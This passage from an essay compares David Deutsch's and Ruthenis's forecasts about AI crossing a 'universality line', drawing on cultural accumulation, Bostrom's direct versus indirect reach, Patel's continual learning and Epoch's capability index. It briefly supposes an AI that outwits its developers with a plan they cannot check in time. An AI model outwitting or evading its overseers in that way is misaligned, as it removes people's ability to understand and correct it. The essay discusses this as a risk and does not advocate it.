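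Ruthenis's critic in the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* has a different explanation, in which humans crossed no special line. Many animals can observe, remember and experiment, but language let people pool what each had learned, so knowledge built up over the generations. The change was gradual for the people living through it, though it looks sudden compared with the history of life.

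On this view, we should expect a long period with little progress, because there were few people and they had poor ways of preserving knowledge. Suppose people make one invention per million person-years. A population of 10,000 would then produce one invention a century, while eight billion people would produce 8,000 a year. The smaller population might also lose an invention if the few people who understood it died.

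There is some evidence that population matters. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies before industrial technology reached them. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds. But the Trobriand Islands had fewer kinds of tool than Tikopia, despite having five times as many people. Deutsch accepts that population has some effect but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor. His example is ancient Athens, which achieved much more than the rest of the world.

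Stone tools also suggest that knowledge accumulated. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in toolmaking methods from the past 3.3 million years. Early methods took two to four steps. By 600,000 years ago the most complex took about seven, and later ones took as many as eighteen. This looks more like complexity starting to grow faster than like a sudden jump, although we can't tell from the tools whether their makers' brains were changing too.

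For Deutsch's explanation to be right, prehistoric cultures must have suppressed new ideas in almost everyone, almost everywhere, for thousands of centuries. He admits that such effective oppression is hard even to imagine. Small populations and lost knowledge explain much of the stasis without assuming such suppression. His explanation may be more helpful for comparing societies that had similar resources but progressed at very different rates.

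If accumulated culture made humans capable, a new AI wouldn't have to wait as long as we did, because it could learn from everything people have written. But language models have already learned from that writing, whether or not they are universal. Crossing the line would give them a new way to use this knowledge, a smaller gain than our ancestors made by building it up from almost nothing.

### Opposite forecasts from one premise

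Deutsch and Ruthenis agree that people have already crossed the universality line, so an AI that crossed it would only be joining us. But Deutsch concludes that no AI could be superior to us in kind, while Ruthenis expects AI to quickly surpass us.

A distinction in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helps explain how they can disagree. A system's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach includes what it could eventually do by building other things. A person can't multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second, but people have built computers that can. Bostrom accepts that if people can eventually build a superintelligence, our indirect reach is as great as the superintelligence's. Its direct reach could still be much greater than ours.

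Deutsch's argument about indirect reach doesn't address the danger Ruthenis fears, which comes from direct reach. An AI that outwits its developers this year is just as much of a problem even if their descendants could have understood its plan. To make a forecast from universality, Deutsch and Ruthenis each have to add assumptions about speed, memory, copying and goals.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person, so it could do a year's worth of that thinking in about 53 minutes. Deutsch expects people to keep up by using the same technology, but developers can run a program on a faster chip as soon as they have one, and nobody knows how to run a brain on one. People could use fast computers as tools, but they would have to trust work they had no time to check.

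The same is true of memory. Developers can give an AI more memory by adding hardware. People have had notebooks for thousands of years, but they still have to read them a page at a time.

Developers can also copy an AI with everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Deutsch points out that a copy has to share the original's hardware and other possessions. The commenter who debated Ruthenis similarly doubted that a mildly superhuman AI would have enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies. These limits are real, but each copy that does run is fully trained from the start.

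Deutsch also thinks forcing a mind to serve a single goal makes it worse at handling unforeseen difficulties. If so, an AI restricted to one goal would be less capable than an AI without that restriction, and less dangerous than Ruthenis fears. Ruthenis thinks a general planner can accept any goal without losing ability. Deutsch's evidence is the stasis of prehistoric cultures, which may have had other causes, so his claim needs better support.

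### Learning on the job

Patel proposed a more specific line in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He argued that language models lack the human ability to keep learning on the job. A model can learn things during a conversation, but it usually starts the next one without them. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

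Patel expected a huge jump in the value of AI once developers solved this problem. Copies of one model could work at many different jobs and combine what they learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing. This could plausibly drive Ruthenis's feedback loop, though Patel's system would keep getting correction from the world, unlike the one Ruthenis describes.

By the end of 2025, Patel expected the change to be more gradual. He compared it to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 and later models have kept getting better at. He thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it could take another five to ten years.

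Partial forms of this ability already exist. Some coding assistants save notes for later sessions, although the model's weights stay the same. In 2025 the software company Cursor was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. That model learned after deployment, but it learned only one narrow skill, and engineers had set up the training. Systems can also differ in how many examples they need, how long they retain what they learn and how much they forget when they learn something new.

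AI systems in 2026 could work longer on their own, but they still needed people to correct them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. These figures suggest that the systems' progress wasn't yet self-sustaining, though they don't measure lasting learning.

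### What a capability index can show

If some AI system had already made a large jump, we might expect to see it in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on its capability (C), the test's difficulty (D) and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones (a):

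expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

These are some of the scores that Epoch gives in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Model | Released | Score |
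|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose at about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows a change in slope in 2024 and no large jump since. The slope changed around the time companies began training models to reason at length. Reasoning at length may have been a new kind of ability, but heavier spending on a method that improved gradually could also have changed the slope this way.

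The index also shows why a sudden rise on one test is weak evidence of a jump. If a is 0.4, a model needs to gain only about 15 points on the index to go from 5% to 95% on the test. At the recent rate that takes a year, so a test can go from almost impossible to almost solved while the index rises steadily.

But a steady index doesn't rule out a jump. It gives each model a single number, and a new ability will hardly affect that number if few of the tests require it. Most tests also measure a model as it is, with limited time to answer. A model that could learn on the job might score no better on its first day than one that couldn't, and pull ahead only after months of work.

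Researchers could look for Patel's line by giving several systems the same unfamiliar job for six months and measuring their work every week. They would have to let the systems decide what to remember, and compare them with people new to the job. If most systems levelled off after a few days and one kept improving, that would be much better evidence of a line than a high score on the index. If newer systems levelled off later and later, learning on the job would look like one more ability that comes in degrees.
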